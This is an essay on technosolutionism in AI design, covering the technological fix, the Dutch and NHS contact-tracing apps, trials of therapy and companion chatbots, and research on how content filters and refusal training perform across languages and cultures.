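# Technosolutionism and AI Design: Why Claims of Universally Safe or Emancipatory Features Are Contested

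## What technosolutionism is and which claim is in dispute

Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as problems that technology can solve, often by redefining the problem to fit the tool. People mostly use the word as an accusation, for example against a city that responds to burglary with cameras or a company that responds to loneliness with a chatbot. In artificial intelligence, the accusation usually concerns a feature, meaning any designed property of a system that is expected to produce a social result. Examples include content filters, age checks, and the open release of a model's weights (the numbers set during training), which lets anyone run and alter the model.

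The dispute is over the universal claim, which is that a feature makes a system safe, fair or liberating in every setting where people use it. Hardly anyone objects to the features themselves. Critics of the claim argue that results depend on context, meaning the people, language, norms, institutions and power relations around a system. They say a feature that works in one context may do nothing, or do harm, in another. The dispute is older than the AI industry and began with a nuclear physicist.

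### From the technological fix to solutionism

Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965 for an engineering remedy to a problem that most people would call social or political. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces the idea back to Howard Scott, who led a movement of American technocrats after the First World War. Scott liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who kept falling off crowded running boards. Laws, policing and public education had not solved the problem, so the engineers built cars with no platform to ride on.

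Weinberg's own first case was a proposal to prevent riots with air conditioning. In August 1965 the police treated a Black motorist harshly in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, and a week of rioting followed. Two days after it ended, Weinberg wrote to Donald Hornig, President Lyndon Johnson's assistant for science, that riots seemed to come in the hottest part of the year, so the government should air-condition the slums. A few days later he sent the idea to John McCone, who chaired California's inquiry into the riots, and put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings, or about $270 each. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, quotes both letters and adds that no written reply survives. Weinberg told Emmanuel Mesthene, a philosopher at Harvard, that the approach was "superficial and possibly heartless" but had the advantage "that it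 just might work".

The proposal is a typical technological fix. It doesn't require the people of Watts, the police or the landlords to change. It treats discomfort as the cause of the riot because discomfort is something engineers can reduce.

The next year, in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked more generally whether there are remedies that remove a social problem, or at least make it easier to handle, "without requiring a change in the individual's social attitudes". By social engineering he meant the laws, moral teaching, schooling and organisation that reformers use to get large numbers of people to behave differently, which is slow and frustrating work. A technological fix takes people as they are. For example, a safer car can protect people who insist on driving drunk when they crash, and an intrauterine device requires only one decision, whereas the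 contraceptive pill requires one every day. Weinberg considered the hydrogen bomb the nearest thing yet to a fix for war, because it frightened governments out of fighting large wars without making people kinder.

Weinberg then conceded much of what critics have said since. He wrote that fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. "Technology will never replace social engineering," he wrote, but it can give the social engineer more options and more time. Yet Johnston credits him with promoting, as an article of faith, the belief that innovation could resolve any social issue. He probably did both. Johnston also found that Weinberg was careful about feasibility when he wrote for social scientists and optimistic when he spoke to engineering graduates.

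Half a century later, the writer Evgeny Morozov applied the argument to Silicon Valley in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He attacked what he called solutionism, a word he borrowed from architecture and urban planning and described as "unabashedly pejorative". Part of his complaint was the familiar one that solutionists recast messy social situations as neat problems with computable answers and assume that whatever works in Palo Alto will work in Penang.

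Morozov added that what a solutionist sets out to remove was often never a problem. Some inefficiency, ambiguity or opacity in politics or everyday life may be a virtue. Where a real problem does exist, he argued, the solutionist changes it into a different one in the course of solving it. One of his examples was the online-course start-up Coursera, which had five random classmates grade a student's work and averaged the marks. This solves the problem of grading hundreds of thousands of students cheaply. But if education means learning to think critically, with help from someone who already can, that is not the problem universities exist to solve. Weinberg had noticed a related effect and did not mind it. He wrote that a "crisp and beautiful technological solution" helps people to focus on the problem it solves, and he doubted that his contemporaries would have worried nearly so much about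 running short of energy if nuclear power had not been available to supply it.

Both terms have since become insults. Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, consider this unfortunate and propose neutral definitions. They define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem that needs only minimal political power or economic incentive to change what individuals do, and no change in social norms. Electric cars are one of their examples, since they make the air cleaner without changing how people commute. Techno-solutionism is a more ambitious outlook, optimistic about the revolutionary potential of science and engineering, and its proponents accept changes in norms and often want them. Examples include smart cities, the more radical kinds of geoengineering, and computer systems that would take over managing a country's economy. Sætra and Selinger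 therefore describe techno-fixes as conservative and techno-solutions as radical, and they place Facebook in the second group because Mark Zuckerberg presented it as a way to unite the world by changing how people communicate.

They object that Morozov includes too much in his definition, which lets people condemn something as technosolutionist without having to argue that it is bad. The definition includes a suspicion of bad faith, though outsiders can rarely know an entrepreneur's motives. It also includes a charge of misdiagnosis, though a diagnosis that looks wrong may be a new way of seeing the problem.

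Most critics have not adopted Sætra and Selinger's definition of techno-solutionism. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, lists solutionism as part of an ideology and gives the example of believing that AI tutors can deal with unequal education. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, defines "digital solutionism" as the belief that technology can resolve complex problems without any fundamental change to economic structures, consumption or political power. That definition is nearly the reverse of Sætra and Selinger's and much closer to what they call a fix.

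From here on, "technological fix" means a technical remedy that requires little change in behaviour, norms or institutions to address a social problem, much as Weinberg used the term. "Technosolutionism" means the habit described at the start. This is closer to Morozov's sense than to Sætra and Selinger's, but without the accusation about motives. Whether the habit did any damage in a particular case is then a question of evidence.

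### The universal claim and its three parts

Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) give a very clear statement of the universal claim in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, though they reject it. Their paper is about search engines, recommender systems and chatbots, the platforms through which people find information. They worry about capture, in which a state, a firm or some other group takes over a system and uses it for its own ends. They point out that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses certain questions about Tiananmen Square, and that regulators in China require AI models to respect the country's "core socialist values". They want platforms to be emancipatory, meaning that they help people free themselves from domination, and they want communities to build and alter the platforms themselves. They reject the idea that there are "key elusive design tricks waiting to be discovered"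 that would make platforms "universally emancipatory and safe from capture" in every cultural and political setting.

They attach no name to that view, and perhaps no one holds it in so blunt a form, but parts of it are common. The universal claim is that the feature causes the result, that the result follows in every context, and that the feature is enough by itself. Each of these parts can be wrong even when the others look sound.

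Imagine a social media company that installs a filter to delete messages containing abusive words. Complaints of abuse halve in every country where the company operates, and it takes no other measure at the time. But complaints fall just as much at rival services with no filter, because a few thousand organised harassers have all left for a newer site. The filter has nothing to do with the fall, and only a comparison with services that lack one would show this.

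Suppose now that the filter does reduce abuse on the English-language service, with no staff behind it. The company then switches it on in Penang, where users mix Malay, English and Hokkien in a single sentence and insult each other in words that are not on the list. Abuse there continues as before. The filter alone caused the fall in abuse on the English-language service, but it did not have the same effect in Penang.

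Suppose instead that the filter works in every language, and a proper trial shows that abuse returns whenever the company turns it off. The filter may still work only because moderators add new spellings every week and restore messages it deleted by mistake. Without the moderators, harassers would find spellings that evade the list within a month, so the filter helps reduce abuse but isn't enough on its own.

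The right repair depends on which of these has happened. A longer word list would help in Penang, but it would waste money where the filter never had an effect and would help only briefly where nobody is left to maintain it.

### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) is the standard catalogue of how such claims go wrong. It covers fair machine learning, a field that tries to build algorithms that do not discriminate. Programmers learn early to abstract, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything else. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or workplace as a whole and not of the software inside it. They name five "traps", and many of their examples concern risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss a court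 date if released before trial.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which a social criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. A developer might guarantee that its risk score, with the right thresholds, keeps racial disparity below some percentage. But judges decide whom to jail or release, and they follow the score in some cases and ignore it in others. They may depart from it more often for one group than for another, so the developer cannot guarantee the same limit for their decisions, even if its calculations were correct.

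The portability trap is the failure to understand that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. A programmer can treat predicting reoffending, loan default and poor performance at work as the same task, but what counts as fair may differ even between two courts. Selbst and colleagues mention a well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper" to go around any classifier, which is about as close as researchers come to a universal claim.

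The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which depends partly on procedure and context and remains contested. An automated résumé screen that wrongly passes a candidate creates a little extra work for the employer at the interview stage, while a risk score that wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous can keep that person locked up. Mathematics alone cannot determine how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

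The ripple effect trap is the failure to see how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system it enters. Judges who see a risk score before they decide may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or they may resent a private company's intrusion into their work. Scores used in sentencing can also shift judges' values. Because the scores measure dangerousness but not rehabilitation, judges may come to favour keeping dangerous people off the streets over rehabilitating them.

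The last trap is the solutionism trap, the failure to recognise that the best answer may involve no technology. Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing a court date is in practice a proxy for being poor. If it is, a bus ticket might do more good than a better prediction. Researchers who start from the model and work outwards to include more of the social setting never reach the question of whether to build the model at all.

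The traps challenge different parts of the universal claim. The portability trap is about context. The framing and ripple effect traps concern whether the score causes a fair outcome at all, and whether it could do so without the judge's cooperation. The formalism trap is more fundamental, because people who disagree about what fairness is will also disagree about whether the feature delivered it. The solutionism trap would remain even if the universal claim were true, because a feature could work everywhere, unaided, and still be a worse use of money than bus tickets. Designers can use this catalogue to decide where to look for problems, but not to estimate how often features fail. Selbst and colleagues also call most individual work in their field excellent on its own terms.

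### The weak critique and the strong one

Some critics make only the weak critique, that no feature is enough to make AI safe or emancipatory in every setting. Others make the strong critique, that the search for such features is itself harmful, which requires much more evidence.

The weak critique is now widely accepted. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters in complex systems, argues that AI safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, organisations and incentives around the technology, and that no specific technical solution can guarantee it. The paper recommends senior posts for safety staff, rewards for habitual sceptics and honest reviews after near misses, but says that these organisational measures can improve safety but cannot guarantee it either. By that standard no remedy is sufficient, so the weak critique alone gives no reason to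 prefer organisational remedies to technical ones.

*LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which concerns language models in emergencies, accepts that technology can often help, provided that the social setting supports it. It objects to vendors who imply that their customers no longer need people, which is a commercial version of the "enough by itself" part of the universal claim. Where nobody can guarantee that an automatic system is safe, the paper would put training and hiring professional interpreters first. Technical researchers can accept these points and still work on technical solutions. For example, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) offers a technical strategy against sameness in what language models write. It admits that the strategy "risks the same solutionism trap", but justifies pursuing it because technical solutions are "one lever among many".

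The strong critique would trouble those researchers more. One version of it is that quick fixes displace more demanding reforms. Morozov argues that they drain support from such reforms by promising fast and cheap results, and that administrators watching their budgets will probably choose the method that produces the most graduates per dollar, even if its idea of education is thin. *Expert Assessment* similarly argues that faith in AI can draw money, research and political attention away from other remedies. One of the experts it quotes complains that "everything has to be AI now", even where a plain statistical query would do the job with a tenth of the energy.

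In another version, Powles and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that bias is a social problem and that treating it as a computational one hides its roots. They complain that deference to technologists has let the pursuit of computational fairness narrow thinking in ethics, law and the media. A successful fix can also turn out badly. Their example is a facial recognition system that performs poorly on women of colour. If engineers correct it, the operator can identify those women more reliably, which does not help them if the operator wants to keep them under surveillance.

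This last case shows that the strong critique does not depend on the weak one. A recognition system that worked equally well on every face, in every country, without support from anyone, would escape the weak critique entirely, and would be a better surveillance tool as a result. The weak critique can also apply without the strong one, since a filter can be far from sufficient without crowding anything out.

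Mitra and colleagues make both the weak and the strong critique in one paper. Their weak critique is that design is "necessary but in itself not sufficient" for an emancipatory platform. They also insist that they are not arguing against research on technical safeguards. But unless that research joins a broader movement against the power of the large technology companies, they expect any gains to be temporary, and they warn that the work may tighten the companies' hold and feed ethics washing, a show of ethics that stands in for change. Their strong critique therefore applies only if the research proceeds without the movement, which makes the warning bleaker for readers who doubt the movement will come.

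Displacement is difficult to establish because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, such as that the money for the filter would have gone to moderators, or the money for online courses to seminars. Morozov supports it with an argument about administrators' incentives, and *Expert Assessment* relies on expert opinion and earlier writers. Both give good reason to think that a fix can displace reform, but they do not show that fixes usually do. Weinberg, by contrast, told Hornig that air conditioners might make riots less likely for long enough that "more profound social changes" could improve things permanently. Whether a fix displaces reform or gives it time to work depends on what a government does once the pressure eases, which the design of an air conditioner does not determine.

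## How a social problem is redefined to fit a technical tool

Morozov complains that solutionists change a problem in the course of solving it, but this is hard to prove because officials and companies rarely announce that their aims have changed. Siffels and Sharon (2024) documented a case in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*. They examined nine months of official statements about the Dutch government's coronavirus app and found that its stated purpose kept changing while the plan to build an app stayed the same.

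Siffels and Sharon describe a process that begins when someone proposes a tool for a problem that people already recognise. As the tool takes shape, people find that it can't solve that problem but can do something else. They first treat this other use as a bonus, then as the tool's purpose, and end up judging the tool by it. Siffels and Sharon object to constructing a problem carelessly, with no debate about what is wrong or what else might help. They don't object to constructing problems in general because, following the sociologist Bruno Latour, they think nobody ever finds a problem ready-made.

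### The Dutch contact tracing app

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has recently met and warning them. In the spring of 2020, staff at the 25 Dutch municipal health services did this by hand and could not keep up. The government saw the shortage of tracers as one of the main obstacles to lifting the lockdown. On 7 April the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced that apps would support the tracers' normal work. A phone would log nearby phones and warn its owner if the user of one of those phones tested positive. De Jonge wanted 60% of the population to take part, enough for the app to replace some of the manual work.

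Siffels and Sharon read committee advice, press conferences, parliamentary debates and the minister's letters to parliament from April to December 2020, looking for passages about what the app was for and how to tell if it worked. They also read a Slack channel where developers, journalists and civil servants discussed the project, and spoke to some of the people involved.

The purpose began to shift on the weekend of 18 April, when the ministry held an "appathon" to test companies' prototypes in public. The moderator asked the director of the health services what an app could do that tracers could not. The director replied that it could warn people at once and reach strangers, such as a fellow diner in a restaurant. Both were real advantages, but neither had much to do with a shortage of staff. That same weekend, a user on the Slack channel pointed out that the health services had complained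 of a problem of scale, not too little data.

Google and Apple then narrowed the options. Their software runs almost every smartphone, and they let tracing apps use their new contact-logging system only if the records stayed on people's phones and did not go to a central database. This protected privacy and still let apps warn strangers quickly, but it ruled out two of the purposes under discussion. Mapping the spread of the virus needs central records, and sharing the tracers' work needs personal data that the system could not pass on.

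By May the ministry's list of requirements described an app "in addition to" contact tracing, which must not disrupt the work of the health services. An advisory committee objected that the list seemed to lead towards one particular app, and asked for criteria for success and failure. De Jonge answered in June as if the purpose had always been to quickly reach contacts whom patients could not remember. In September he declined to name a target for uptake.

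The ministry's app, called the Coronamelder, came out that autumn, and 22.5% of the population downloaded it. The ministry's evaluation relied instead on the finding that, of the people who requested a test and said the app had warned them, 99.8% had not yet heard from a tracer. This suggests that the app warned people before tracers did, but it doesn't show how many of them had caught the virus. The figure would also tend to rise if the tracers fell further behind, so leaving the original problem unsolved would make the app look better on the new measure.

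Siffels and Sharon go too far when they write that slow tracing was not a problem that needed solving until the app came along. A week before de Jonge's announcement, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) had argued in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission* that the virus spread too fast for manual tracing to contain, and that instant warnings might control it. The ministry may therefore have replaced a poor reason for the app with a better one that it could have given at the start. If so, slow tracing was a real problem, though parliament still never properly debated the change.

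### Three harms and a late ethics review

The first harm Siffels and Sharon identify is to democratic decision-making. The minister's announcement surprised even the directors of the health services. Within a week, sixty-one academics and other experts wrote an open letter urging the government to keep the option of having no app. The appathon was open to anyone but accepted only apps. Siffels and Sharon admit that policymaking seldom moves neatly from problem to solution, and that officials often settle ends and means together. But they say that in this case the adjustment went only one way, with the problem redefined to fit the app.

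The second harm is that large technology companies gain power over public policy. Germany, Norway, England and France had all chosen apps with central storage when Google and Apple announced their rule, which ended the debate over storage early. The rule was good for privacy, but no parliament had voted on it. The companies had this power only because governments had already decided they needed an app.

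Siffels and Sharon call the third harm an "orphan problem", meaning the original problem persists but nobody is working on it. The Dutch tracers were still short of staff. In October 2020 the idea of a second app resurfaced, this time developed by the health services themselves. Infected people could use this app, GGD Contact, to list their own contacts and save the tracers some work. It came out nine months after the Coronamelder, which had cost €23 million, and it attracted no comparable press coverage or public calls for experts. Neither app could reverse the years of budget cuts that had left the health services understaffed.

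The evidence for this third harm is the weakest. Siffels and Sharon suggest that the first app used up the available energy and attention, but they also say that GGD Contact may have faced harder privacy problems. The documents don't show that the €23 million would otherwise have paid for tracers.

Siffels and Sharon are more convincing when they argue that ethics focused on design has a general weakness. Reviewers arrive after someone has decided to build the technology, so they can only recommend a better version of it. The Dutch ministry commissioned an ethical analysis of the Coronamelder, and many people praised the app as a model of privacy and transparency. The expert panel asked under what conditions a contact tracing app is effective, but not whether an app was the right answer to the health services' problem. Selbst and colleagues call this omission the solutionism trap. An earlier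 review could have considered a better database for the tracers, or more tracers.

### What the app in England and Wales achieved

There is good evidence, however, that one contact tracing app worked. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) studied the app used in England and Wales from its launch in September 2020 to the end of that year. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people it warned later developed symptoms and tested positive, which is similar to the rate among contacts found by human tracers.

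Wymant and co-authors estimated the number of infections averted in England and Wales in two ways. The first, a model, gave 284,000 cases, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000. Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, used a similar model and list its inputs: the number of warnings, the share of warned people who are infected, the share of onward infections that a warning could still prevent, how well people quarantine, and how many further cases each infection would have led to. The second method compared similar neighbouring local authorities that differed in how many residents used the app. It gave 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, later estimated that the app averted about a million cases and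 9,600 deaths in its first year.

The model depends on assumptions about how people behaved after a warning, which nobody observed directly. The comparison of neighbours could overstate the app's effect if careful people were more likely to install it. But even the lowest estimate for England and Wales is large, and it suggests that an app could help without the 60% uptake that de Jonge first wanted. This supports his June letter, which said that an effect was likely even at low uptake.

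An app can save thousands of lives without addressing the problem that prompted it. Siffels and Sharon can show that a government changed its account of what the Coronamelder was for, and when, but not whether the app prevented infections. Wymant and co-authors can estimate how many infections an app prevented in a neighbouring country. Their estimate doesn't establish whether the app lightened tracers' work, or whether spending the same money on tracers would have prevented more infections.

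### Therapy chatbots and the shortage of therapists

A shortage of therapists is, like a shortage of tracers, a problem of staff and money. A chatbot can hold a conversation at any hour, but it does not add a therapist to the workforce. If developers present it as the answer to the shortage, they redefine the problem as distressed people having nobody to talk to, and they measure success by scores on a symptom questionnaire. Unlike the Dutch evidence, the evidence here consists mostly of trials that measure changes in those scores, not a record of how anyone's stated aims changed.

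The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks of Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104 people). Depression scores fell by 6.1 points among the Therabot users and 2.6 among those waiting. An effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect sizes here were about 0.85 for depression, 0.8 for anxiety and between 0.6 and 0.8 for eating disorders. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) led with a 51% average fall in symptoms among people with depression. That figure covers only the Therabot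 users, so it includes any improvement they would have made on the waiting list.

A much larger trial followed in 2026. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai users ended up 2.15 points better than the waiting list and 2.17 better than group therapy. On a 27-point depression scale, they were 1.99 points better than the waiting list. Post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

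*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), apparently an analysis of the same trial with 977 students, reports that anxiety among Kai users fell from 7.2 to 6.3, a small change. Among those on the waiting list it rose from 7.5 to 8.7, which accounts for more than half of the difference between the two groups' changes. Preventing people from getting worse is also worthwhile, and 57% of the Kai users who began above the clinical cutoff for anxiety finished below it, compared with 7% of those waiting. But anxiety rose just as much in the therapy groups, which had about 20 members each, so Kai's better results are weak evidence of how it would compare with good individual therapy. Kai users also had support from licensed clinicians, who reviewed messages that the software flagged as signs of acute distress and could contact the student.

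Other results are less encouraging. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yeşil, 2026) summarises a trial in *JAMA Network Open* with 400 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities in the United States. Half got a maternal health chatbot and half monthly children's books. After a year, the groups differed by 0.10 points on anxiety and 0.23 on depression, both indistinguishable from zero. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yeşil, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The pooled effect size for depression was 0.21, which was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test. The pooled effect for anxiety was not significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed anyone for longer than three months.

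How effective mental health chatbots appear depends on the comparison group. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials with students, gives effect sizes of about 0.4 compared with little or no treatment, but no reliable advantage over other conversational programs, based on only two comparisons. In a small trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone and found no significant differences between the groups. Perhaps the therapeutic design adds little and people benefit mainly from having something to talk to, or from expecting to benefit.

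### Companions and loneliness

Loneliness seems a better fit for a chatbot, since a lonely person may well want conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the largest trial on this question. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

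On average, people finished the study slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Both coefficients were −0.02, on scales spanning three and five points respectively. Every group used a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues point out, holidays or the change of season could explain either result. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. However, the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk to it more.

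The researchers did assign the design features, and the differences were small. At equal amounts of use, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04, and this advantage faded with heavier use. The text version reminded people of the value of human connection most often, in about 23% of its messages, yet its users were lonelier and more dependent than the voice users. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a companion safe by having it recommend human company, though it is not a direct test because the versions differed in many other ways.

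*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a proper control group. For three weeks, 183 people spent ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives, good or bad. Results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports one study in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another, daily texting with a companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer, though the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. If these findings hold up, introducing lonely people to each other might do more good than giving them a chatbot, although it would be harder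 to arrange in the middle of the night.

### Whether relief is enough

One objection is that relief is worth having even when the cause remains, as with painkillers for a broken bone. An anxious student may have to wait months to see a therapist, so the realistic alternative to Kai is often a waiting list. Wang (2025) reports a trial that tested the effect of a cognitive behavioural therapy chatbot on depression and loneliness among university students. Its conclusion was that such tools could be especially helpful to students under financial stress. The chatbot does not remove the financial stress, but a poor student still benefits if it eases their depression.

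The reply is strong for depression and anxiety, because symptoms are a large part of the problem and measuring them redefines very little. It is weaker for loneliness. Fang and colleagues distinguish the feeling of isolation from actual isolation, and a chatbot could relieve the feeling while leaving the actual isolation unchanged or making it worse. The reply does not address the shortage of therapists. Lower symptom scores among students who were not in therapy do not increase the number of therapists. If fewer of those students then needed a therapist, the waiting list might shorten, and a trial could measure whether it did.

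The reply also depends on the relief lasting and causing no harm elsewhere. So few trials have run past three months that lasting relief is mostly untested in adults, and harms to minors are a separate matter. Whether there is harm elsewhere depends on whether chatbots displace other care.

### What would show that chatbots displace other care

Displacement could happen to an individual, who might talk to a chatbot instead of calling a friend or a doctor. To detect this, researchers would need a control group without a chatbot, participants who have other care available, and a count of the appointments they make and the time they spend with people. The trial of Kai cannot provide this evidence because Shoshani and colleagues excluded anyone already in psychotherapy or on psychiatric medication. The trial with new parents found no significant difference in postpartum check-ups or emergency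 visits, which is modest evidence against displacement of medical visits. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and linked companionship with a chatbot to less time with people in person, and through that to lower well-being. The indirect effect was only −0.02, and because the study did not randomly assign users, the effect could have arisen because some users' social lives were already shrinking.

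Displacement could also happen within an institution, which is closer to what Siffels and Sharon mean by an orphan problem. A university might buy a chatbot and then leave a counsellor's post vacant. A trial that randomises students can't detect this, because both groups depend on the same budget. Detecting it would take something like the comparison of neighbouring local authorities in England and Wales. Such a study would match universities or health districts that adopted a chatbot with similar ones that did not, and check whether their spending on therapists, vacancies and waiting times later diverged. The case for displacement is strong if the adopters cut staff or stop hiring, but if their waiting lists shrink while staffing holds steady, the chatbot has relieved the shortage.

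Reading the documents in chronological order would also help. If a health service says it is buying a chatbot to shorten its waiting list, a reader could check whether its reports a year later still give the length of the list or only the number of chatbot conversations.

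## Why a safety feature that works in one setting can fail in another

A chatbot that calmed anxious Israeli students might not help nurses in Lagos. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to foresee this the portability trap, and researchers can now measure the problem in two common safety features, content filters and refusal training.

A content filter is usually a small model that reads each message, scores it for harm and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Refusal training changes the chatbot itself. Developers show it harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and it learns to respond to new requests accordingly. Developers build both features in similar stages. Someone lists harm categories, people label examples, a model learns from the labels, and someone decides how bad a message has to look before the system acts. A change of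 language, dialect, culture or use can break the feature at any stage, and the right repair depends on which stage broke.

### Who writes the harm categories

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a test of AI safety in ten African languages, including Amharic, Wolof and isiZulu. They drew their first list of harms from an academic benchmark and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those sources were not written mainly for African countries, so the researchers also consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa and settled on ten categories. Every model they tested scored below 60 out of 100 at assigning prompts to the right category. The models had the most trouble with "systematic risk" and "ethical risk", which resemble concerns raised in African policy papers. But one model adapted to African languages scored only 58 in English and 55 in the African languages,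 so these categories may be hard to apply in any language.

A safety category such as copyright can apply in different places even though the law differs. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages. One prompt, meant to get a chatbot to break copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired at the start of 2016. A chatbot that refused the request there would be protecting an expired copyright.

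### Who labels the examples

In an early study of dialect bias, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that labellers of several widely used hate speech datasets tended to rate tweets in African American English as more toxic than other tweets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive. Labellers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was in, so at least some of the bias came from people misreading the dialect.

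Other researchers asked whether people from different groups agree on what is harmful. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues had about 1,400 people in eight countries rate the severity of 66 harmful topics. In 2023 Aroyo and colleagues had 119 raters from the United States and India judge 990 conversations with chatbots, with about 52 ratings per conversation. The groups differed, though often not by much. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, the average harm ratings of different demographic groups ranged from 0.77 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that groups kept their rating patterns whether or not an image showed an aspect of their identity.

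Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets of safety ratings, the only ones they found among 1,062 candidates that recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. They sorted raters by country into four groups using the World Values Survey, which places countries on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were rated unsafe by only one of the four groups. A developer who hired no raters from the group that considered an item unsafe would label it safe.

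The 10% figure needs some caution because an item counted if it was more likely than not that only one group would call it unsafe, and a group could have as few as three raters. Where raters used a scale, any rating above "completely safe" counted as unsafe. With a stricter cut-off, the share falls to about 3%.

Adding raters' country to their age, gender and ethnicity improved predictions of their ratings in six of the eight datasets, but it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by less than 5% on average. Most of the disagreement came from differences between individuals, so hiring raters from more countries helps but doesn't guarantee that a filter will suit any particular person.

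Human raters are expensive, so a developer might use a language model to simulate each group's ratings instead. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four models. On the dataset with ratings from all four groups, none of the models reliably beat answering "unsafe" every time. The models were better at identifying items on which the groups would disagree, which could at least help a developer decide where to pay for human ratings.

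### What the model learns

A model learns mostly from the languages with the most training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compares refusals across 23 languages. On average, models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, 78.9% in languages with a moderate amount, and 43.9% in languages with little. Even in the languages with the lowest scores, the models' internal activity separated harmful from harmless requests far better than chance, so they had learned to recognise harmful requests in those languages but not to refuse them reliably.

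For *AfriGuard*, a language model wrote realistic local scenarios in English for each country, then two harmful and two harmless prompts for each scenario. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers checked the results, leaving about 1,000 test prompts per language. Azime and colleagues scored each filter on a measure called F1, which falls when a filter misses harm or flags harmless messages. Nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1 out of 100 or less in the African languages, where guessing would score about 50. They failed in different ways, with Llama Guard and WildGuard, two well-known filters, mostly missing harm and the others leaning towards flagging harmless messages. A stricter setting would therefore help some of them and make others worse.

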